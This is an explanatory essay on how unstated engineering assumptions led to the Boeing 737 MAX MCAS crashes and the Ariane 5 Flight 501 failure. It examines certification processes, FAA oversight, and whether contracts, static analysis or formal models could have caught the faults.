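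Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that trained crews would respond correctly, so evidence that a trained crew responded badly counts against it. The earlier Lion Air flight shows that pilots could recover from the fault, but the "major" ranking was justified only if nearly every crew would recover, including inexperienced ones. The JATR noted that US airlines generally hire only pilots with at least 1,500 hours of flying, while some other countries let co-pilots fly airliners with an ordinary commercial licence. Boeing sold the MAX to airlines in both kinds of country.

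Every airliner depends on some skill from its pilots, and no design can survive every possible mistake. The NTSB holds that manufacturers should limit the consequences of the mistakes pilots are likely to make. Boeing could have identified those mistakes for MCAS by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and giving them, without warning, a false AOA reading and all the alerts it triggers.

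## Why were the MCAS assumptions not reviewed again?

Boeing had an obvious chance to reconsider its assumptions about pilots in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator again, but reviewers later found no sign that it had redone the written safety analysis. Neither Boeing's procedures nor the FAA's required this, and many of the people who might have asked for a new analysis didn't know that MCAS had changed.

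### Three revisions and one analysis

Boeing specified what MCAS should do in the requirements for the Speed Trim System, which MCAS is part of, and gave each revision a letter. The software used a lookup table, which stores values for a program to use under different conditions, such as different aircraft speeds. The JATR compared the revisions with Boeing's safety analyses.

| Revision | What it contained | Documented safety analysis the panel found |
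|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Failure analysis and system safety assessment |
| D (early 2016) | Low-speed values, added during flight testing | None |
| E | The version the FAA certified | None |

In the failure analysis, engineers consider failures singly and in combination and trace their effects through the aircraft. Boeing did this for Revision C, and its system safety assessment also stopped there. The FAA therefore certified a version of MCAS two revisions later than the one Boeing had analysed. (The JATR identifies Revision E only as the certified version and doesn't explain how it differed from D.)

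The values added to the table allowed MCAS to act in conditions that the analysis of Revision C had not covered. The change may have been easier to overlook because adding values to a table can look like a smaller change than writing new software.

### Boeing's reasons

Boeing decided that high speed was the critical case for MCAS, so adding low-speed values did not require a new assessment. An FAA spokesman gave the *New York Times* the same explanation after the second crash. According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, he said the change "did not affect the most critical phase of flight", meaning higher cruise speeds, and that low speeds often call for larger control movements.

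He is partly right, since the tail has less effect at low speed. But an aircraft with its nose down speeds up, and a 40% increase in speed nearly doubles the force from the same stabilizer movement. The argument also leaves out false activations of MCAS, which became far more likely once a faulty vane could trigger it in ordinary flight.

Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would re-trim fully after each. This was a circular reason for not reopening the analysis, since a new analysis should have tested that assumption.

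Boeing's engineers also relied on the tanker when they decided that MCAS was not "new or novel". But the tanker's lookup table, like Revision C's, contained only high-speed values, so even if the tanker's record was good evidence for Revision C, it could not support the values Boeing added in Revision D. The JATR thought Boeing should have treated MCAS as novel anyway and should have clearly pointed it out to the FAA's technical staff.

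Boeing's analysis of faulty AOA vanes had a similar gap. It covered only the worst case, in which the aircraft loses the reading on one side and gets a false one on the other. Boeing had already ranked this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS.

Analyzing only the worst case, in which both vanes fail, can miss a change in the effects of a milder and more frequent failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both vanes fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough even for a catastrophic failure, and adding MCAS doesn't change that rate. Now suppose that a single false reading, which crews could previously manage, leads to a crash in 1 case in 100 once MCAS responds to it. A single faulty vane then destroys an aircraft once in 10 million hours, which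 is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

### The simulator session in 2016

The missing analysis is compatible with the NTSB's account of the 2016 simulator session, after which Boeing kept the "major" ranking. The NTSB describes pilots judging how serious a failure was, while the JATR was looking for a documented risk, failure or safety analysis. The JATR also found it unclear how Boeing used pilots' checks of a design in the rest of its development process, so a session could have confirmed the ranking without anyone revising the safety assessment.

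Boeing may also have recorded the session somewhere the panel did not look. The panel spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents. Export controls and the confidentiality of accident investigations limited its access to some information.

Boeing did reconsider the hazard, but the session tested only how pilots handled a moving stabilizer. To find out what might start that movement, engineers had to consider what would happen if each signal MCAS used was wrong.

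It is not clear that anyone at Boeing was responsible for insisting that the MCAS assumptions be reviewed again. Each team designed its own system and assessed its safety, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) panel could not identify an independent group that coordinated the assessments. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how changes would work together. The panel accepted this practice as long as the engineers had solid information, but thought they might not have had it because Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents.

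### A rule about changed parts

The Changed Product Rule determines which version of the safety regulations applies when a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft. The modified parts must generally meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer can propose an older version if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest version would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX was derived from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so it had to meet a mixture of requirements from different decades.

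Under the rule, manufacturers do not have to prove again that unchanged parts are safe, and the review focuses on changed parts and anything the changes affect. The JATR pointed out that the AOA sensors were neither changed nor affected. They were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS only used their readings, so it did not affect them, but a faulty sensor could now affect MCAS.

Suppose the owner of a lift installs an automatic brake that uses the old weight sensor under the floor. An inspector checks the brake because it is new, but doesn't check the sensor because it hasn't changed. A false reading from the sensor used to display the wrong number, but now it can also stop the lift between floors.

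The JATR's members recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors. This recommendation may not represent a consensus, because the FAA had asked for members' recommendations whether or not the others agreed. The observations and findings, including those on Revisions C to E, came from the whole team.

The JATR team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. It did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, how systems work together, or how people use them. The rule also left a lot of room for judgement. The FAA had not clearly defined terms such as "affect", and officials disagreed about how to apply them. According to the team, reviewers were meant under the rule to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft unless someone shows otherwise.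 Boeing instead addressed the changes one at a time in its submissions and showed that each met particular regulations.

This approach left out at least one relevant check. Section 25.1302 of the regulations requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, alone and in combination with the rest. The MAX's certification record lists no exceptions to this section, but Boeing applied it only partially and did not identify MCAS as covered. As a result, nobody designed tests of MCAS based on human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it.

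When the FAA considered pilot training, it was concerned that the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B training, which pilots could complete without a simulator. AIN (2020) reports that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator sessions largely to limit costs. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects in its earlier derivative aircraft and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing extended MCAS.

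### How the paperwork divided MCAS

Because the MAX was officially a modified 737, Boeing wrote many of its certification documents as revisions of those for the NG. An engineer who revises an old document tends to add new material wherever it fits. MCAS shared its computer, its sensors and the stabilizer with other functions, so its description was scattered. The JATR concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

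Boeing also updated the NG's hazard assessments instead of writing a new one for MCAS. Engineers are supposed to use these assessments to find hazards early and change the design to remove them. The JATR thought Boeing had used the updated ones mainly to describe a design it had already chosen. On that basis, Boeing concluded that training and procedures were enough to keep MCAS safe.

Boeing recorded its assumptions about pilots in internal coordination sheets, which it kept apart from its requirements database. When assumptions and requirements are stored together, engineers can link them, so anyone who changes a requirement can see which assumptions need rechecking. Otherwise, that person has to remember that a separate sheet exists.

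The JATR found no obvious feedback loop to ensure that the assumptions stayed valid as the design developed. When Boeing raised the limit on a single MCAS movement, this arrangement gave engineers no prompt to ask whether a four-second response was still fast enough. (The Ariane code had a similar gap where BH was concerned.)

Boeing had agreed to follow an industry guideline, ARP4754A. Manufacturers who follow it have to identify and check the assumptions behind their requirements, and it includes a section on modifying existing aircraft. But the FAA agreed that Boeing could limit its use to the changed areas of the MAX. The JATR found many instances in which Boeing's process did not meet the guideline's objectives.

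### Approval by Boeing's own staff

The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to check and approve work on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes.

At first the FAA let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA had initially reserved the right to review MCAS, but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process.

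Delegation is common among aviation regulators, and the JATR did not think its extent alone made the MAX less safe. But a regulator can sensibly delegate a low-risk item only if it has good reason to think the risk is low. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA concentrated on other changes, which AIN lists as the larger engines, the landing gear and the new electronically controlled wing spoilers. The JATR believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

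It is less clear whether commercial pressure on Boeing's delegated staff contributed. The JATR found signs of "undue pressure" on employees who worked on the MAX's certification. The transportation department's inspector general also found evidence of such pressure at Boeing in the same period, but Insurance Journal reports that none of it related directly to the MAX. Neither review connects the pressure to the missing MCAS analysis.

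Barriers to communication with the FAA are a more direct explanation. Boeing's procedures required delegated engineers to try to resolve questions inside the company before involving the FAA's experts, and to submit a summary of any conversation they then had with the FAA. These steps would have discouraged informal questions that might have revealed how much MCAS had changed.

### What the FAA was told

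The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled a detailed timeline of the certification but made no recommendations. It assessed the FAA's oversight in a second report in February 2021.

Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA early but briefly. In a May 2012 presentation, MCAS took up two lines in 482 slides, according to Insurance Journal. The inspector general concluded that Boeing had decided as early as 2013 to play down the novelty of MCAS, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020). The minutes that the House committee obtained match this conclusion.

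Boeing then failed to submit certification documents detailing the later changes to MCAS, according to a Reuters report, carried by NDTV, on the inspector general's timeline. The FAA received the MCAS safety assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, months before it certified the aircraft in March. FAA managers told the inspector general that such late submissions were not unusual, AIN reports, but the JATR judged that the hazard information arrived much too late for the FAA to influence the design. The assessment also left out Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*).

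The FAA's flight-test personnel knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for training said they did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Several certification engineers first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, when the FAA began its own detailed analysis more than two months after the Lion Air crash, according to the timeline quoted in The Columbian. Boeing therefore did not keep the new MCAS entirely secret from the FAA, but the FAA staff who most needed to know about it were unaware of the change.

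The pilots' operating manual could have helped spread the information. Boeing's draft described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description around the time of Revision D, without a formal process for getting agreement from specialists in certification, operations and human factors. The JATR found that the FAA board that evaluates pilot training was therefore not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

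Gates reports that the FAA relies on manufacturers to point out significant changes. For MCAS, the two safeguards, Boeing's own analysis and the FAA's review, therefore depended on the same judgement. Boeing believed that the low-speed extension was not critical, so it had no reason to repeat its analysis and little reason to draw the FAA's attention to the change. If that belief was wrong, both safeguards would fail together, much as Ariane 5's two identical inertial units did.

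Boeing clearly knew about another safety problem and withheld it. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the Democrats who led the House inquiry, wrote to the inspector general about an alert that should have warned pilots when the two AOA vanes disagreed. The alert was inoperative on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. They wrote that Boeing discovered the fault, kept building aircraft with it, and concealed it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. The alert was separate from MCAS, but the episode makes it harder to attribute all of Boeing's silence to honest misjudgement.

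The second report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG) supports the JATR on the main point. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved the regulatory system fundamentally flawed, and accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee's senior Republicans were milder. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), they agreed that the FAA had followed its process and said that it and Boeing must re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The two sides disagreed about blame, but both accepted that an aircraft could pass certification based on false assumptions.

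### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in exchange for a delay in prosecution. Less than a tenth of this was a criminal fine. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million.

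In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Many of the families opposed the request, but the judge granted it in November 2025.

Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022, which meant that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond reasonable doubt. The jury did not have to decide whether Boeing as a whole had told the FAA enough.

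The criminal case helps explain the gaps in training and in the manual, but it explains less about the missing safety analysis. Forkner worked on manuals and training, while Boeing's engineers were responsible for the safety assessment. If he had fully described the extended MCAS to the FAA's training staff, they might have asked for simulator sessions, which could have helped the crews. But the safety assessment would still have stopped at Revision C unless someone had also told the certification engineers and they had asked Boeing to update it.

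## Would contracts or formal proof have prevented the accidents?

A contract would probably have saved Flight 501 if it had covered the whole inertial reference system (SRI) and someone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The best-known proposal, writing a bound next to the faulty conversion, might not have been enough. For the 737 MAX, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving what a system can and can't do) could have shown how a stuck vane and incomplete re-trimming lead to a crash, but only if engineers had included both in the model.

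### The rule for reusing a component

Engineers write E ⊨ A when an environment E satisfies an assumption A, and C ∥ E for a component C running in that environment. The component meets the contract (A, G) if, for every environment E:

if E ⊨ A, then C ∥ E ⊨ G

In words, whenever the environment satisfies the assumption A, the component and environment together satisfy the guarantee G. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the component's maker proves this if-then statement once. Whoever installs the component then shows that the new environment satisfies A, and G follows.

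The maker's proof carries over to the next system, but the installer's doesn't, because it covers only one particular environment. If the new environment doesn't satisfy A, the rule doesn't apply.

A weaker assumption makes a component easier to reuse, because more environments satisfy it. If the programmers had protected the conversion of the horizontal bias (BH), the SRI would have needed no assumption about BH's size. Designers can either build a component to tolerate a condition or leave every later installer to check for it.

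### When two guarantees depend on each other

The rule needs care when two components rely on each other. Suppose two clocks set themselves by each other, and each maker guarantees that its clock is right if the other one is. These guarantees don't ensure that the clocks are right, because both could be an hour slow without breaching either guarantee.

The argument becomes sound if it has a starting point and moves forward in time. Suppose someone sets both clocks correctly at noon, and each clock's reading at any minute depends only on the other's reading a minute earlier. Then both are right at 12:01, therefore at 12:02, and so on. This works for guarantees that nothing goes wrong at any step, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, if two people each promise to go through a door after the other, both can keep their promise by standing still forever.

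Boeing's view that several false MCAS activations were no worse than one relies on step-by-step reasoning. It holds for any number of movements as long as the pilot fully reverses each one, but it fails after a single incomplete correction, like the Ethiopian captain's first.

The Ariane 5 project may have skipped checks because it relied on other checks that it also skipped. In a Usenet discussion of the accident, Eachus claimed that the project skipped a requirements review because a full test would follow, then cancelled the test because the software hadn't changed. He also claimed that there were no tests or reviews at all, which the inquiry board's account contradicts. A weaker version of his point fits the evidence, since the project relied on the equipment tests to justify leaving the real SRIs out of its simulations.

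### The two accidents as contracts

For Ariane, the contract would have to state the exact limit on BH. A slide in *Introduction* (Miné, 2012), from a university course on program analysis, reproduces the line of Ada code that failed. The line divides BH by a constant *q* before converting it to a 16-bit integer, so BH has to stay between −32,768*q* and 32,767*q*. This confirms Garlington's suspicion that the software scaled the value.

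| | Ariane's SRI | MCAS, as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | BH stays between −32,768*q* and 32,767*q* for as long as alignment runs | After a false command begins, the pilot stops it within *τ* seconds and fully reverses it before the next |
| Guarantee | The SRI keeps sending correct attitude and velocity | The stabilizer is never more than 0.27*τ* degrees out of position |
| Earlier environment | Ariane 4's trajectory satisfies the assumption | In the high-speed version, false commands were rare and moved the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees |
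| New environment | Ariane 5's trajectory does not | None of the three crews satisfied it with the *τ* of four seconds that Boeing used |

The condition "for as long as alignment runs" matters as much as the limit itself, because the same code would have met its contract on Ariane 5 if alignment had stopped at lift-off.

Engineers can check the Ariane assumption by calculation. They know the planned trajectory before launch, so they can work out how BH responds to it. They can then repeat the calculation for the fastest trajectory that variations in the rocket and the weather could produce, and compare the highest value with the limit. Even the rough estimate made earlier would have been enough to reject the unit.

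Engineers have to measure *τ* for pilots with real crews, because no equation gives its value. The result is a range of times, with some crews slower than any chosen limit. The contract therefore becomes probabilistic. If crews satisfy the assumption in at least 97% of cases, the guarantee holds in at least 97% of cases.

Suppose that 100 crews face a false activation without warning and all of them respond properly. Boeing could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 crews in 100 would fail to do so. If false activations occur once in 100,000 flight hours and every failure to respond destroys the aircraft, there could still be as many as 3 losses in 10 million flight hours, which is 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The same trial would be sufficient if false activations occurred no more than about once in 30 million hours, so making the equipment more reliable reduces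 how much engineers have to prove about pilots. Even then, the result would apply only to crews and cockpit conditions like those in the trial.

### What Jézéquel and Meyer proposed

Meyer created Design by Contract and the programming language Eiffel, which supports it directly. Each routine has assertions, which are conditions the computer can check. A precondition must be true when the routine is called, a postcondition when it finishes, and an invariant throughout.

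Jézéquel and Meyer suggested that the conversion routine should have carried the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. Asked whether this would have prevented the crash, they answered "probably yes". They gave three ways in which it might have done so:

- During testing, a violated assertion would have produced an error that testers could see.
- In flight, it would have triggered an exception, though they thought the SRI's limited computing time would probably have ruled this out.
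- In reviews, a quality team would have checked that every call satisfied the precondition. They considered this the most important.

They concluded that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly". Tom DeMarco, a writer on software management, agreed in a letter to the magazine and added that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem.

The conversion that failed was inside the alignment function, and the whole inertial reference system (SRI) came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, so both the routine and the software that called it were old. The relevant change was outside the unit. This is a difficulty for "Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane", which says that a review would have shown Ariane 5's calling software violating the expectations of an Ariane 4 routine. In a newsgroup exchange in 2000, Meyer said that Eiffel programmers normally reuse a module through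 its contract, and David Gillon replied that the project had reused a complete piece of equipment, not a software module.

Gillon's objection is serious because an engineer who installs a sealed unit doesn't usually read the preconditions of its internal routines. For her to learn of the contract's limit on BH, someone has to translate it into a limit on the rocket's motion and put that in the unit's specification. The inquiry board wanted the specification to state this kind of restriction.

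### Garlington's objections

Ken Garlington had worked on flight-control software since 1984, including that of the F-16 and F-22 fighters. He argued that Design by Contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to save Flight 501. In the first draft of his reply, Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*, listed five conditions for the review to succeed:

1. The programmers write the right assertion in the code.
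2. The reviewers have the expertise to see the problem.
3. They read the code, and not just other documents.
4. They pick out this assertion from all the others.
5. They have the necessary information about Ariane 5.

If each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the review would have had only a 33% chance of finding the error. Those chances would need to average about 87% for "probably yes" to be right.

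Garlington doubted the first condition because the team had thought an overflow improbable, and programmers can't write an assertion for every improbable event. This argument is less convincing for BH. The engineers had already identified seven variables that might overflow, so they needed only seven assertions.

His doubts about getting the assertion right are stronger. Garlington showed that the example in the article would not have worked as written. It treats BH as an integer, although the error occurred while the software was converting BH into one. It also has no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large to convert. And it leaves open where `Maximum_bias` comes from. If programmers took it from the rocket's specification and the scaling covered a smaller range, the precondition would allow values that the conversion couldn't hold. (A magazine column of less than two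 pages is not flight software, so these slips don't show that a careful team would have made them.)

The reviewers would also have needed to know how large BH could become. The requirements may not have given this figure, so a reviewer might have had to trace BH back through every calculation that produced it. The supplier's staff knew the SRI, but another company was responsible for the rocket as a whole. In Garlington's experience, the senior engineers who understand the whole system often prefer reading prose to reading source code.

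The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification. Garlington doubted that a reviewer with many assertions to check would have challenged that decision, and the reviewer might have been the person who made it.

A precondition would still have made the missing information easier to notice. A reviewer who has to confirm that BH stays below a limit needs a trajectory, whereas a reviewer with no precondition has no obvious reason to ask for one. In *Re: Ariane 5 failure*, Harris (1996), an engineer at Hughes Training, argued that somebody should have asked anyway. He distinguished verification, which tests a product against its specification, from validation, which tests whether it does what the user needs. Because the specification omitted the trajectory, verification would have missed the fault, but people doing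 validation are supposed to question the specification itself.

Garlington is clearly right that contracts weren't necessary. An integrated test with the real SRIs would have revealed the problem without any assertions, since a complete shutdown is hard for testers to miss. This also contradicts DeMarco's claim that almost no other defence would have worked.

Jézéquel later took a more modest position on a web page where he collected comments from Dewar and other readers. He wrote that Design by Contract was neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. He added that assertions belong to the specification even though programmers write them in the code, and that tools can extract them for people who don't read code.

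Robert Dewar, a prominent advocate of Ada, accepted the value of clear interfaces but found the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". He argued that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, and that a language can only encourage good habits. Wes Groleau, an engineer at Hughes, thought Meyer should have written "might have" instead of "probably would have".

Eiffel's supporters had a practical argument for a language with built-in assertions. Ted Velkoff had written preconditions as comments in about 8,000 lines of Ada and C++, then coded the checks by hand. It worked, but he had to keep two versions of every condition consistent. He admitted he was guessing, but he thought only a fifth of programmers would accept the extra work, and that most would if the language did the checking for them. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the inquiry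 board also wanted better methods for keeping code consistent with its justification, and wanted engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code, but neither recommendation requires Eiffel.

Groleau's wording seems right for a precondition on the conversion routine. "Probably" is justified for a contract on the whole unit, because the people installing the unit would have seen a limit on the rocket's motion and had the trajectory to check that limit against.

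### What a run-time check does next

Garlington's most important objection is that an Eiffel assertion that failed in flight would have shut down the SRI just as the existing check did. The SRI's computer detected that BH didn't fit and raised an exception. An assertion would also have raised an exception, and the rule was that any exception stops the processor.

A run-time check protects a system only if someone has specified a safe response. In the newsgroup reply *Re: Ariane 5 Failure*, Garlington (1996) asked a critic of the shutdown what the programmers should have done instead. He argued that an inertial unit in alignment mode cannot produce valid data, so returning to the program might not have saved the rocket.

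He was probably wrong about this particular case, because the SRI could have discarded BH and kept tracking the rocket's attitude. But to know that this was safe, a programmer had to know that nothing in flight used BH, a fact about the system that the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` doesn't contain. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board demanded more broadly that designers of critical software confine exceptional behaviour, so that an error in one function doesn't spread to others.

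Testing software with assertions on and flying it with them off can hide errors. The flight version runs at a different speed, so testers may miss timing errors. Garlington also documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with the checks on and incorrect code with them off. Nick Leaton replied that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they don't trust. That is sensible advice, but engineers still need to test the version that will fly.

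### What static analysis could establish

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One method, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as ranges, and calculates which ranges the program could produce. It can therefore cover every possible run at once, whereas each test covers only one.

In a simplified example with invented rates, suppose BH starts at zero at lift-off and grows by at most 0.25 integer steps per millisecond. Alignment continues for 40 seconds, or 40,000 milliseconds, so BH can reach at most 10,000. This is below 32,767, so the analysis proves that the conversion is safe. If BH can grow five times as fast, the upper limit becomes 50,000, and the analyser reports a possible overflow. Without a limit on the growth rate, the analyser has to allow for any value and reports a possible overflow on Ariane 4 as well.

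*Verification of Embedded Software* (Cousot and Cousot) reports that an analysis of this type found the origin of the Flight 501 error after the accident. The Cousots developed abstract interpretation, so they had an interest in its success. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013) identifies the tool as Polyspace, a commercial analyser. The result shows that an automatic method could find this fault in the real program, but whether it would have prevented the accident also depends on how many other warnings it produced and what engineers would have done with them.

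False alarms are unavoidable in general. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the website of a tool developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, explains that no mechanical method can always determine correctly whether a program may have run-time errors. Astrée's designers chose to report every possible error and accept occasional false alarms, which they reduced by specialising in control software. IEEE CSS (2019), the control engineers' society, reports that Astrée analysed the flight-control code of the Airbus A380 in 14 hours with no false alarms.

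The Ariane engineers had already dismissed a similar warning from their own analysis. They could have dismissed an analyser's warning too, or silenced it by entering a range for BH that they had not checked. With the tool, though, someone has to enter a range explicitly, and can rerun the analysis when the trajectory changes. Le Lann's paper on the accident lists "proof of dimensioning" and proof of the design as separate subjects. For BH, such a proof of dimensioning would have had to connect the size of the integer to the rocket's flight.

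The launcher industry adopted the method. MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* reports that EADS, a European aerospace group, used Polyspace to check all its Ada launcher software, including code from subcontractors. MathWorks sells Polyspace, so its account is better evidence that EADS used the tool than of how much it helped.

Proving more than the absence of run-time errors takes much more work. Engineers on the driverless Météor metro line in Paris specified its embedded software in a mathematical language called B and proved that the program matched the specification. According to the Cousots, the specification had 115,000 lines, and engineers had to do 27,800 proof tasks by hand. Nobody had since claimed to find an error in the software. The Cousots noted that any remaining errors could only be at the interfaces, because the central control software was not written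 in B and might not satisfy the proof's assumptions about it. Ariane's problem was also at an interface, so proving the SRI's code correct would not have removed it unless the engineers had also proved something about the trajectory.

Some wrong values cause no run-time error. The Cousots cite a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop a Scud missile in 1991, killing 28 soldiers. Its clock counted in tenths of a second, and a binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. The error would have been less than 0.03 seconds after eight hours, but after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it was about 0.34 seconds, enough to put the Scud some 500 metres from its calculated position. The software relied on an unstated limit on how long the battery would stay switched on, and exceeding that limit raised no exception.

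### What a proof about MCAS would need to include

A run-time error analyser would probably have found nothing relevant in MCAS, because on the accident flights the software did what its requirements specified. A precondition limiting the angle of attack to plausible values might have rejected the Ethiopian reading, which was about 59 degrees above the other vane's, but it might well have accepted the Lion Air reading, which was only about 20 degrees too high.

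Engineers would have needed a model of the whole loop: the vane, the software, the stabilizer and the pilot. They could then have used model checking, in which a computer explores every state the model can reach. As the Cousots point out, the result applies to the real system only if the model is faithful to it.

A small calculation shows how much the result depends on the engineers' inputs. It uses MCAS's full 2.5-degree movement and several descriptions of the pilot. The pilot who trims for eight seconds is from the earlier example, and 1.6 degrees is 64% of the first movement.

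| What the model includes | Stabilizer error at the fifth command | Limit over many commands |
|---|---|---|
| The vane is always right in ordinary flight | 0° (no command occurs) | 0° |
| The vane sticks, and the pilot fully reverses each movement | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| The vane sticks, and the pilot removes 64% of the total error each time | 3.9° | 3.9° |
| The vane sticks, and the pilot trims for eight seconds each time | 6.1° | None in the model |

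The pilots in the last two rows each leave an error of 0.9 degrees after the first command. One trims until most of the force on the column is gone, which takes larger corrections as the error grows, so the error levels off. The other always trims for the same time and falls further behind with each command. "The pilot mostly re-trims" could describe either of them, so engineers would have to write a more exact assumption before they could prove anything.

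Even the third row is only partly reassuring. Its limit of 3.9 degrees is below the 5 degrees reached in a simulator, where two uncorrected movements made the column too heavy. But that limit holds only if the pilot keeps making the same proportion of the needed correction, and the Lion Air crew's last few corrections fell short after more than 20 commands.

Engineers can find the same fault through a hazard analysis, without a proof. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Leveson, they consider each command a controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or continue it for too long. For MCAS, one dangerous case is a nose-down command when the angle of attack is normal. Engineers then look for anything that could cause that command, including a faulty angle-of-attack vane. To judge the consequences, they still need to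 work out what the pilot might do and which other warnings a faulty vane would set off.

Boeing's engineers had already raised both the possibility of a single faulty vane and the risk of ending up far out of trim, so the company had the main facts a formal analysis would need. A formal model could have combined these facts to show that the trim error accumulates, but not how often crews would trim too little.

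### Which method catches which assumption

The methods differ in how well they deal with assumptions that nobody states, that reviewers don't see, or that a later change makes false.

| Method | Nobody states it | Reviewers don't see it | A later change makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition in the code | Helps only if a programmer thinks of it | Helps people who read the code | Helps if someone rechecks the callers |
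| Contract for the whole unit | Helps if the specification must list restrictions | Helps the installer directly | Helps if every new use requires a check |
| Static analysis | Good for run-time errors | Good, because it works from the code | Good if engineers rerun it with new input ranges |
| Model of equipment and people | Limited to the behaviour engineers include | Puts assumptions in one place | Good if engineers update the model |
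| Test in the new environment | Good for the conditions tested | Good for the conditions tested | Good if engineers repeat it |

For Ariane, static analysis or a contract for the whole unit would have dealt with the central weakness if someone had supplied the new trajectory. A realistic test would also have needed the trajectory, but nobody would have had to know about the variable BH.

Boeing had already written down its assumptions about pilots, so restating them in formal notation would have helped little unless engineers had also linked them to the requirement for how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

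## What was changed after the accidents?

After each accident, engineers repaired the product and investigators asked for changes to the process behind it. A change can remove the component's dependence on an assumption, so that it works whether or not the assumption holds. It can also limit the harm if the assumption fails, or make the assumption visible to people who can check it. For example, the owner of a lift could install a cable strong enough for any load that fits in the car, add a brake that catches the car if the cable snaps, or display the weight limit.

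### The Ariane recommendations

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board made 14 recommendations and wanted the project to act on most of them before the next flight. Five of the recommendations directly concern reuse.

| Recommendation | Assumption it deals with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off alignment immediately after lift-off, and run no software in flight unless the rocket needs it | BH stays within its limit during flight | Removes it |
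| Never let a sensor stop sending its best available data | An exception in one SRI will not also occur in the other | Bounds it |
| Put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | The unit can handle the new rocket's flight path | Makes it visible |
| State every restriction on the use of equipment that contains software | Installers know the unit's limits | Makes it visible |
| Review the substance of justifications, not just whether someone has made the checks | The reasons for leaving a variable unprotected are sound | Makes it visible |

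Switching off alignment is the most complete fix, and the wider rule against running unneeded software also protects against undiscovered faults. Keeping sensors running only limits the harm from an error, because a faulty unit may still send wrong data.

The board wanted a separate software review for each item of equipment, with the participation of the industrial architect, the company responsible for the whole rocket. The supplier knew the SRI and the architect knew the trajectory, so such a review would have combined the two pieces of information needed to find the error.

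But a supplier can list only the restrictions it knows about. The SRI's designers had not worked out what values BH might take after lift-off, so they might not have listed a limit on it. Realistic tests can expose assumptions that nobody has noticed, so the board also asked for complete simulations before every mission, using as much real equipment as possible, and for a review of how thoroughly engineers had tested existing equipment.

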